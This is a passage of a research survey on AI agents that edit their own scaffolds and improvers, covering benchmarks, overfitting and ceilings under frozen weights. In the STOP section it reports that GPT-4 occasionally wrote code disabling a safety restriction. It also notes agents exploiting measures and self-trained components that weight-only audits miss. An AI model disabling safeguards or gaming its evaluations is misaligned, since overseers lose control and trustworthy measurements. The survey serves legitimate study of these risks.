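Many of the surviving edits are written instructions rather than code. One new instruction for MiniMax is to create a first version of the required file early, and one for Qwen is never to repeat a failed command unchanged. Others add automatic messages. After 50 tool messages, MiniMax's scaffold sends a message that the model seems to be stuck and should choose the smallest remaining step. Qwen's scaffold responds to a failed tool call with a reminder to create any missing file.

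One task shows how that reminder can help. Under the original scaffold, Qwen wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it. Under the edited scaffold, it recreated the script, corrected it, and checked the output before stopping.

### An outside improver with the full record

Self-Harness gives the model a summary of what went wrong, whereas *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the improver the code, scores and logs of every earlier version. It saves these as files, which the improver searches with ordinary commands. The improver is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and it often works on scaffolds for other, weaker models. Meta-Harness therefore automates the engineer's job without requiring an agent to edit itself.

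A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of records, far more than the improver can read at once, so it has to read selectively. On Terminal-Bench 2 it opened a median of 82 files per round, about half of them old code and half logs. Access to the logs seems to improve results a great deal. In a text-classification test, the median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy when the improver had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries, and 50.0% when it had the logs themselves.

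In the Terminal-Bench search, the improver used this history to compare failed attempts. It started from a scaffold that scored 64.4%, and its first six attempts all scored lower. The first two, at 58.9% and 57.8%, contained different bug fixes but shared a new instruction to clean up after a task. The improver concluded that this instruction was making the agent delete files it still needed. It then tried the bug fixes without the instruction, and the score recovered to 63.3%.

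On the seventh attempt, it left the existing logic unchanged and added a command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools, which saves the model two to four steps of exploring its environment. The change took about 80 lines of code and produced the best version so far.

The finished scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built scaffold it extends. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best rival. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the scaffold and to score it. They checked the code for task-specific text, which would catch a copied answer but not a general rule that happens to suit those tasks.

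Their other experiments kept the test questions separate. On text classification, the chosen scaffold reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method described earlier, and needed less than a quarter as much added text. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead was smaller (73.1% to 70.2%). A scaffold that finds similar solved problems raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points.

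A higher average score can come from solving the same tasks more reliably or from solving new ones. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness and ran each task many times to tell these apart. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the single-attempt success rate rose by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from cases that the original scaffold had solved at least once in 64 attempts.

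Some edits make new tasks solvable. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from several documents, depended on an article about the film producer George Litto. The original scaffold used the question as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The edited scaffold instead searched for the name that the first search had returned, and it found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

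### Do the improvements carry over to new tasks?

Searching for a better scaffold involves many attempts at the same tasks, so some of the gain may come from the repeated attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a similar method, AHE, and a budget of five attempts per task. When the models had no access to the tests, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% and the edited one 67.4%. Making five attempts with the original and letting the model pick the best gave 72.3%.

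With the tests available, making five attempts and keeping any that passed scored 82.0%, while the best of five with scaffold editing scored 79.0%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to scaffold editing, because a good scaffold can be reused on many later tasks, whereas repeated attempts take extra computation on every task. In this case, though, the edited scaffold was only slightly better than the original, scoring 69.7% on a single attempt compared with 67.6%.

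In long games, by contrast, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues note that these games leave room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback along the way.

The quality of the starting scaffold also matters. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had five frontier models improve simple scaffolds and kept the test tasks hidden until each model submitted its final version. They measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each improver covered:

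g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best combination of model and coding tool raised the score from 24% to an average of about 45%. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, scored 61% with the same target model and no tuning. The best improved scaffolds beat five ready-made ones on questions about office documents and on research in a fixed collection, but fell short on general-assistant tasks. Weak starting scaffolds improved far more than strong ones. The improved versions kept only part of their gain when a different model ran them.

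One run on the document questions supports the concern about repeated attempts. In its last three revisions, Claude Opus 5 only raised the number of parallel attempts at each question, from three to six.

Ursekar and colleagues also found that larger and broader edits were associated with larger gains, while detailed reading of logs was not. The first finding fits poorly with the small edits in *Self-Harness*, and the second with the importance of logs in *Meta-Harness*. The findings about logs may be compatible, since Lee and colleagues removed all access to logs, whereas every improver in HarnessOpt-Bench could read some of them. The best size for an edit may depend on the starting scaffold, because a crude scaffold has less working behaviour to damage.

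Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, make the last point precise. If an agent succeeds on a share p of tasks, and an edit fixes a share r of its failures but breaks a share q of its successes, the net change is

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq.

Suppose an edit fixes a fraction r of the tasks an agent was failing and breaks a fraction q of the tasks it was solving. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks benefits if q is less than four times r. An agent that succeeds on 73% benefits only if q is less than about 0.37 times r. An edit that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one, even if it fixes and breaks the same fractions for both.

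To compare methods, Xia and colleagues gave each the same starting scaffold, the same DeepSeek model and the same 300 recorded attempts at 100 programming tasks. They then tested the resulting scaffolds on a different benchmark, DeepSWE, where the starting agent scored 73.2%. *Meta-Harness*, *Self-Harness* and *TransHarness* each gained about 13 points from tasks they fixed, but lost 16.8, 13.0 and 9.7 points respectively from tasks they broke, for net changes of −4.1, +0.3 and +3.2. Most of these methods had not faced such a strict test before, but Xia and colleagues developed *TransHarness* and had to adapt the rival methods, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking.

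| Method | What is editable | Who edits | What decides | Gain outside the search tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's whole program | The best version so far | Score, cost and time on a fixed set of tasks | None reported for the main run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own program | An agent from the archive, following o1's diagnosis | New agents must still edit code; score and number of children affect selection | +14.7 points on Polyglot after evolving on SWE-bench; +4.5 the other way |
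| Self-Harness | One configuration file | The same model that does the tasks | A gain on one task set and no loss on the other | +21, +14 and +14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, on tasks also used to accept edits; +0.3 on DeepSWE |
| Meta-Harness | The program around the model | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in the original experiments | Score on the search tasks, sometimes with the amount of added text | +7.7 points over ACE on text classification; +4.7 on mathematics; −4.1 on DeepSWE |
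| TransHarness | Guidance that code triggers in certain situations | A model, followed by a review step | Replay on old logs and a check of the reasoning | +3.2 points on DeepSWE |

*TransHarness* limits each edit to the situations where it is relevant, in order to break fewer tasks. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, finds where they diverged, and writes guidance with a trigger that determines when it applies. Under one early draft, an agent that was about to finish had to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A review found a successful attempt in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so under the final version the agent has to fix only the failures its own change caused and report the rest.

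Before accepting a piece of guidance, the system replays it on logs from other tasks. It rejects guidance that would appear in nearly every run, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A separate check then rejects guidance that depends on the solution to the original task.

This approach needs a fair amount of experience. With attempts at only 25 or 50 source tasks, the edited agent did worse on DeepSWE than the original, and it did better only with 75 or more. With all 100, the method also improved an already strong agent, raising DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek's own scaffold from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on the same benchmark in a simpler scaffold.

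## Does a better scaffold make the system better at improving itself?

Most of the gains described so far are on tasks, such as repairing programs or answering questions. An agent that improves on these tasks after its scaffold changes has not necessarily become better at finding the next change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for the field, separates task performance from the ability to improve, because a system can produce stronger agents without getting better at producing them. Gains compound only if some edits help the system make later edits.

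### What compounding would look like

Suppose a system gains g(n) points in round n, and each round's gain is r times the last:

g(n+1) = r × g(n)

Suppose the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.7, the next three rounds gain 7, 4.9 and about 3.4 points, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. If r is 1, every round gains 10 points, and if r is above 1, the gains grow. With r = 1.2, a system that starts at zero reaches about 99 points after six rounds and should gain about 30 more in the seventh.

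A score with a maximum of 100 can't reflect that seventh gain, so gains on an ordinary benchmark must eventually shrink even if the system is still getting better at improving itself. The gains may stop sooner because the model's weights are frozen.

In practice r isn't constant. Easy improvements tend to come first, which lowers r, while a better improver raises it. We can therefore infer little about the improver from the shape of a score curve. Scores can also rise for many rounds with a fixed improver, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine when its original agent made every edit.

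A more useful test gives an old and a new improver the same starting agent and budget, then compares the resulting agents. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets this standard for robots, and adds that a claim of recursive gains requires evidence from several successive revisions, each building on the last. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes one way to run such a test. A model rewrites the text that describes the improvement method, and each new method must then improve the same initial scaffold in two short runs.

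### STOP: an improver run on itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* was an early attempt to build a system of this kind with a language model. In STOP, an improver I is a program that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first improver was short. It asked the model for several better versions of a solution and returned the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also serve as the solution to be improved, provided there is some way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored each improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced on a set of tasks D:

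û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

In each round, the current improver works on its own code, and the result becomes the next improver:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The main task was to write a program that predicts the labels of new ten-bit strings. A string's correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. While editing the improver, the model saw only a template with blanks for the task and the solution, so it could not add tricks specific to this task.

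With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. With Mixtral, an open model, it fell more gradually because most of Mixtral's edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated solutions that ran out of time. A model can therefore be better at a task but worse at improving the program that performs it.

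GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In one case, it wrote an improver that replaced bits of text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. These edits could leave a short task solution working, but they would break the improver's longer code. Sometimes the process stalled because the new improver returned its input unchanged.

To see whether the benefits were specific to the puzzle, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from four rounds with GPT-4 and tried it on five other tasks:

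| Task | First improver (%) | After four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing strings in a grid, from a programming contest | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improvements came mostly from better ways to search. One improver kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something new. GPT-4 also proposed several well-known search methods, including one that nobody seems to have used in a scaffold before. In a small share of attempts, it wrote code that disabled a safety restriction.

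These results show that STOP made an improver better at improving solutions to tasks. They don't directly show that the improver became better at improving itself, because û doesn't measure that. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at one without getting better at the other. They also did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than what experts could write.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

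The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its task and its method of self-improvement both involve writing code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at improving itself as a result. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove the need for this overlap by letting the agent directly edit the mechanism that improves it, whatever the task.

The system starts with a frozen model, a command line and a tool for viewing and editing files. The part that performs tasks makes one call to the model and returns the answer. The improver receives the location of the agent's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. It also receives an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

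On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the new system raised its score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, though nobody had designed its improver for coding. The other tests measured whether it could also improve at tasks outside coding. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

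Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver stays fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
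| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system also beat an existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630. On the robot test, the full system usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. But the differences between the full and hand-adapted systems were not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that an editable improver did about as well as one that people had adapted to each task.

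The gain on paper review looks larger than it is because the starting score was zero. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model knew nothing about papers. According to notes saved during one run, one version accepted 94% of papers, which took hardly any judgement, and was still right 52% of the time. So about 50 of the 71 points may require little more than a correctly formatted answer.

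The format problem also affects the comparison with the fixed improver, which rarely overcame it. An agent that failed an early check in either domain scored zero on all the remaining tasks in both. The comparison is more informative in robot design, where the fixed improver achieved about half the full system's gain, so the editable improver helped but was not responsible for all the progress.

### Moving a learned improver to a new subject

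Zhang and colleagues then tested the improver separately, with a measure they call improvement@k, or imp@k. They give an improver M a starting task agent A and let it create up to k new agents from A and its descendants. M itself cannot change during the test. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A,

where "best" refers to the score on a separate validation set. If A scores 20% and the best of 50 new agents scores 45%, imp@50 is 0.25. Since every improver gets the same number of tries, a higher imp@k is less likely to come from extra search alone, though one improver may still use more computation per try.

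The test subject was new to the system. Agents had to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and match the grades that human experts gave. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had developed on paper review and robot design, and transferred the improver, the task-solving part, both or neither:

| What transferred | imp@50 on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
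| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

This is the clearest evidence that a system had become better at making improvements, not just at its original tasks. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred in the same way. However, the mathematics agents began at zero because their answers were badly formatted, so the improver had probably learned, in part, how to get an agent working on an unfamiliar task. That skill is useful but may help less once an agent works properly.

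The code shows that the improver had also learned methods that aren't specific to papers or robots. It had written a program to record each version's scores and compare recent versions with older ones, and it had created a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that version 55 reviewed papers accurately but too harshly, while version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and planned to combine them. After a later version started accepting nearly every paper, the improver recorded that the last change had gone too far and set stricter rules for rejection.

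It is much less certain that these gains keep compounding. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system keep editing its improver during 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without being changed. The earlier experience seems to have made the first gains larger without raising r in the recurrence, although scores may also have been approaching a limit, which would hide a higher r.

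Another run started with ProofAutoGrader, a grading program written by people, and so avoided the format problem. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than the jump from zero. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### When improvers edit themselves

An agent that is allowed to edit the improver won't necessarily do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran the Hyperagents system on a task called Combat and let it edit everything, but none of the changes it kept affected the improver. In variants that worked on DeepSeek's scaffold and explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the kept changes affected the improver. A system may therefore need prompting to edit its improver.

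The changes can also do harm. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested self-editing more directly than most studies. It used one frozen Qwen model to improve the scaffold of another, which repaired software from the SWE-rebench benchmark. In some versions, the improver could also edit its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds, and in some it could try a draft edit on a training task before submitting it. Training, validation and test tasks were all separate.

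| Improver | Test score after choosing the best round (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 34.0 |
| Fixed, no trial runs | 39.2 |
| Edits itself, no trial runs | 31.8 |
| Fixed, with trial runs | 39.8 |
| Edits itself, with trial runs | 41.1 |

Without trial runs, the self-editing improver saved untested lessons in its own scaffold, and none of the scaffolds it produced beat the original on the validation tasks. The 31.8% is a second measurement of the original scaffold. With trial runs, self-editing gave the best result, about one point above the fixed improver. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated tests of the same scaffold also typically varied by about a point, so the difference could easily be chance.

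Wang and colleagues also explain mathematically why trial runs matter. Suppose a tool call failed either because it timed out or because its arguments were wrong, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Let β describe how similar the evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 if it reveals the cause to 1 if it gives no clue. An improver that only rereads this evidence will choose the wrong repair with probability of at least

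λ(1 − λ)β².

If the two causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, at least 16% of repairs will be wrong. Better instructions for reading the logs can't reduce the error below this limit, but a trial run can because it adds evidence.

This seems to have been useful to the improvers. In runs with five different models, they created 51 prompts, tools and other aids. Many of these located the causes of failures, checked draft edits or recorded which repairs had lasted. The finished VERSE system supplies such tools from the start and also allows self-editing. It improved all four existing methods the team added it to, but that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-editing.

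### Can models build and develop their own scaffolds?

A system that improves itself also needs a model that can write good scaffolds. In 2024, the Auto-Enhance proposal outlined a test of this ability, in which one agent tries to raise another's scores on existing benchmarks. In an early trial, an agent running GPT-4o wrote prompts for a small model that sorted research abstracts. The small model reached 40% and 44% accuracy with these prompts, compared with 0% and 24% with simple ones written by people. The agent needed detailed guidance, including which function to change.

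*HarnessDev* (2026), by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, is a much larger test. It begins with a minimal program that can keep a log and list tools but has no working loop, so it scores zero on every benchmark. Six models each had to turn this program into a complete scaffold, and the researchers tested the results on 2,207 tasks. In a second stage, the models used feedback to revise their scaffolds over ten rounds.

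When each model ran its own scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score at 67.8, compared with 86.2 for scaffolds built by people. GPT-5.5 scored 55.1, and the weakest model, Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 22.8. Results varied widely by subject. Opus scored slightly higher than the human-built scaffold on writing (84.6 to 83.7) and won medals on more of the machine-learning experiments (32.9% to 24.0%). On research questions that require extensive web searches, Opus scored 52.4% and the human-built scaffold scored 92.2%.

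The second stage is closer to self-improvement. *HarnessDev* compared gains on the tasks that provided feedback with gains on held-out tests, first with each model running its own scaffold and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro running all of them:

| Model that revised the scaffold | Gain on feedback tasks (points) | Held-out gain, own model | Held-out gain, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
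| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

Qwen and DeepSeek gained the most on the tasks that gave them feedback, but most of that improvement disappeared on held-out tasks. Opus gained the least on the feedback tasks and the most on the held-out ones. The models were also poor at identifying their best versions. Only two of nine versions they declared final matched the same model's best held-out result.

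The losses under Gemini show that many revisions were specific to one model. This matters less for an agent that will always use the same model, but an agent that switches to a new model may not keep all the benefits of the improvements the old one made.

HarnessDev measures how well models develop scaffolds, but not whether the gains compound, which is an important part of recursive self-improvement. Each model edited its scaffold through an existing coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, rather than through the scaffold itself, so a better scaffold couldn't help the model make the next revision.

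Ursekar and colleagues tested how well five models improved other agents, and found a clear difference between the two models in seven of the ten possible pairs. Giving a model its developer's own coding scaffold, instead of one shared by all the models, brought no consistent advantage. Among well-made scaffolds, the choice of model may therefore matter more to an improver than the choice of scaffold. A crude scaffold could still hold an improver back, as the first Hyperagents improver shows.

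### Making improvement cheaper

A system can also compound its gains by reducing the cost of each round. If running an agent costs a third less, the same budget pays for 1.5 times as many experiments. If those experiments lead to a way to cut the reduced cost by another third, the budget pays for 2.25 times as many as at the start. This could speed up the search even if no single edit became more effective.

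In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for such savings in Pi, an existing scaffold for coding agents. The agents studied logs to find wasted work and explored about 150 ideas in more than 500 test environments. People set limits on performance losses beforehand, and the agents could not change them.

Four changes survived. One lets the agent edit a file and run a test in a single step. Another replaces a long tool output with a short excerpt after the model has received it twice, but keeps the full text available. A third has a cheaper model condense test logs, then uses ordinary code to check that the quotations in the summary are exact. The fourth shortens the conversation at the end of a stage of work if the expected saving exceeds the cost.

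Together, these changes cut token use by 49.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 44.7% with Claude Opus 5 on EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. The cost fell by about a third. The average score dropped slightly, from 44.8 to 42.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 44.8 to 42.2 with Opus 5, though Liu and colleagues call the performance comparable. On Terminal-Bench 4, the cheaper agent solved 15 of 63 tasks, while the original solved 18, but the cheaper agent cost less per solved task ($14.07 compared with $15.91).

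Some of the changes improved performance when used alone. For example, shortening old tool outputs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's EdgeBench score to 47.2 and reduced token use by 6.1%. A designer can therefore choose between a better agent that uses slightly fewer tokens and a slightly worse one that uses far fewer.

Solving each task with fewer tokens may not reduce the search's total by much, because the improver can use more tokens than the tasks do. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) counted the tokens in a Meta-Harness search on mathematics problems. Solving the problems took 11.1 million tokens, and writing the new scaffolds took 68.8 million. Halving the tokens used to solve the problems would reduce the total by only about 7%. To save much more, the improver would have to use the more efficient scaffold too.

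Searching for a better scaffold also uses tokens, so it reduces total token use only if the new scaffold later saves more than the search used. In one experiment in *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), the best new version of a coding scaffold used about 387,000 fewer tokens per task than the version before it, but testing the two candidates in that search had used about 2.2 million tokens per training task. If new tasks bring the same saving, the agent must complete nearly six times as many tasks as the training set contained to save as many tokens as the testing used. A widely used agent would do this quickly, but one that rebuilds its scaffold for every small job might never do it.

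Liu and colleagues plan to start their next search from SoL-Pi, which would test whether a more efficient scaffold helps to find an even more efficient one. They have completed only the first cycle, and they describe recursive efficiency gains as a long-term vision, not an experimental result.

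## What limits the gains while the weights are frozen, and how can that limit rise?

A search for better scaffolds can end because it costs too much or because there is little left to find. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who make the most explicit argument about when improvements run out, conclude that a frozen model limits what its agent can achieve, but that progress towards the limit can be uneven because one new tool may make many further gains possible. They think auditors should care about this because company safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, not scaffold changes.

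### Why gains on a test must shrink

Most test scores have a maximum. Let V(t) be an agent's score after round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η(t) be the gain in that round. If no round lowers the score, then

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ 1 − V(0).

An agent that starts with a score of 0.60 out of 1 has 0.40 left to gain. It can gain 0.01 at most 40 times, or 0.001 at most 400 times, so its gains must eventually approach zero. But a gain can be larger than the one before it. For example, the agent could stay at 0.60 for twenty rounds and then jump to 0.75.

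An agent may also level off well below 1. With a given scaffold C, it can find and check only some of the possible changes to a program. An agent that can't tell whether it has repaired a flaky test may never settle on the right repair, even if its model is able to write it. The isolation script lets the agent check more repairs, so the best score it can reach goes up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues build on two assumptions:

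- M1: changing the scaffold can expand the set of edits the agent can reach, without any change to the weights.
- M2: there is a best score, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

If V*(W, C) is the best score the agent can reach with scaffold C, then

V(t) ≤ V*(W, C) ≤ V*(W).

An agent that keeps the same scaffold levels off at or below V*(W, C). An agent that rewrites its scaffold can raise V*(W, C), perhaps several times and in sudden steps, but it can't pass V*(W) unless someone changes the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra with the proof checker Lean, but this check can't establish whether M1 and M2 hold for real agents.

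They also consider how the score could avoid levelling off. If every round gains at least some fixed amount c, the score after T rounds is at least V(0) + Tc, which eventually passes any limit. They link this case to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But if the score has a maximum, such gains must eventually end, and faster growth in the agent's reach can only delay this, even if a developer retrains the model every round.

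Gains could continue longer on an open-ended measure, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. The proof doesn't apply to such measures, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect a slowdown. The agent may overfit to a fixed set of tests, useful changes may become harder to find, and the agent may start to exploit the measure.

### Do real agents level off?

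To see how gains change over repeated attempts, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, with five runs per problem. The scaffold stayed the same throughout. They scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed, and measured how much each later round added to the best score so far:

| Model | Second round (points) | Third round (points) | Fourth round (points) |
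|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The gains shrink, as the argument predicts for a fixed scaffold, but they might have shrunk anyway. The averages include problems the agent had already solved, which can't add to the gains. The agent also stopped working on a problem once it passed, so only the harder problems were left for later rounds.

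The team then studied 401 sessions of everyday AI-assisted programming at a software company, which included 1,211 commits (saved batches of changes). In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on. On a fitted curve, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before.

However, 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern, with each commit about 86% as large as the one before. People and agents may both make the large changes first and then refine them, which would produce this pattern even without a ceiling. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of capability, since a programmer who gets something right the first time has little left to change.

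A comparison of Claude Opus with the less capable Claude Sonnet was more specific to the theory. If a stronger model can reach better solutions, sessions with it should keep more of the code it writes. But sessions with the two models kept about the same share, 0.55 on the team's measure. The developers chose which model to use, so Opus may have received harder work.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would avoid most of these problems. It would give one frozen model four scaffolds in turn. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each agent would work on the same problems for the same number of rounds, even after it had solved them.

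The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of problems the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If M1 is right, a more capable scaffold should solve problems that a simpler one never does, and only the agent that makes its own tools could raise its plateau during a run. If all four scaffolds eventually solve the same problems, they don't extend the range of problems the model can solve, and an auditor could check only the weights without missing anything.

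Some of this evidence already exists. In the HotpotQA case from Kim and colleagues, the edited scaffold reliably found an article that the original had never found. This is close to what M1 describes, although repeated failures don't prove that the original could never have succeeded. Most of Kim and colleagues' gain on LawBench came from cases that the original scaffold already solved occasionally. So M1 seems to be true in some cases, but much of what looks like new ability may be greater reliability.

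### Where is the ceiling?

M2 is harder to test. An ordinary test has a maximum score that no scaffold can exceed, so M2 is informative only if V*(W) is well below that maximum. Nobody has measured V*(W), and a stalled search doesn't establish it, because another search might find a better scaffold.

The weights still matter, though. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) improved a scaffold for Gemini 3.5 Flash until the agent scored 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the same scaffold, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 14.6%, up from 11.2% with the original scaffold. A scaffold designed for the smaller model might do better, but it would have to raise the score more than fivefold to match Gemini 3.5 Flash. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a study in which a model designed its own improvement process. This process did better than fixed procedures with a strong model, but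 worse with a medium-strength one.

The ceiling's scope is less clear, because V*(W) is the best score with any scaffold the model can construct, and some of those scaffolds call models with other weights. SICA, for example, passed difficult questions to OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that can call any model on the internet could improve whenever a developer released a better one, even though its own weights had not changed.

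An agent can also train a new model as part of its scaffold. In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues tested an agent on LawBench, where it had to choose among 191 criminal charges. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Changes to its scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% while the language model's weights stayed frozen. But the main change was to build and tune a small text classifier, which learns from labelled examples to match groups of characters with charges. The benchmark had 5,332 such examples.

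If this classifier is part of the scaffold, V*(W) has to include the results of every model the agent could train, and may be much higher than the language model could reach alone. If the classifier isn't part of the scaffold, the system no longer has frozen weights, even though the language model is unchanged. An audit that checked only the language model's weights would not detect the classifier.

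An agent can also raise V*(W) directly by training its own language model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own further training. This removes the frozen-weight ceiling, but SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated, so repeated training may have its own limit.

Adding more agents with the same weights may help less than it seems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues define an agent's ceiling as the highest score it can reach on any task, and prove that choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the ceiling of the best agent. The average score over many tasks can still rise. For example, if one agent solves only the odd-numbered tasks and another only the even-numbered ones, each averages 50%, but always choosing the right answer raises the average to 100%.

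Choosing among several agents' answers requires a reliable way to recognise the right one. Without that, the agents can vote, but the vote fails on any task that at least half of them get wrong. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 30 agents, made from two Claude models with different kinds of feedback. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems (42%), while the average agent failed on 36%. The difference could be due to chance, but voting didn't help. Agents built on models from different developers might make more varied mistakes, but the team did not test this.

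### Overfitting and cost

A search can stop producing useful gains long before it reaches V*(W). One reason is overfitting, in which the scaffold becomes better suited to the tasks used in the search but not to others. Xia and colleagues designed RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, to reduce this. The agent can still change any part of its scaffold, but the method restricts which changes it proposes and keeps:

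1. Each proposal can contain only a limited number of separate edits, and the limit falls during the search. This makes it easier to tell which edit caused a gain.
2. A model reads each proposal before testing and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
3. The system runs the original scaffold several times to see how much its score varies by chance. It rejects a new version whose score falls below the best so far by more than this amount.
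4. If an edit raises the score by more than chance would explain, the system also checks whether the gain is worth the extra cost.
5. The system marks parts of the scaffold that have stopped producing gains, so that the improver can remove them.

The rule for cost is

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

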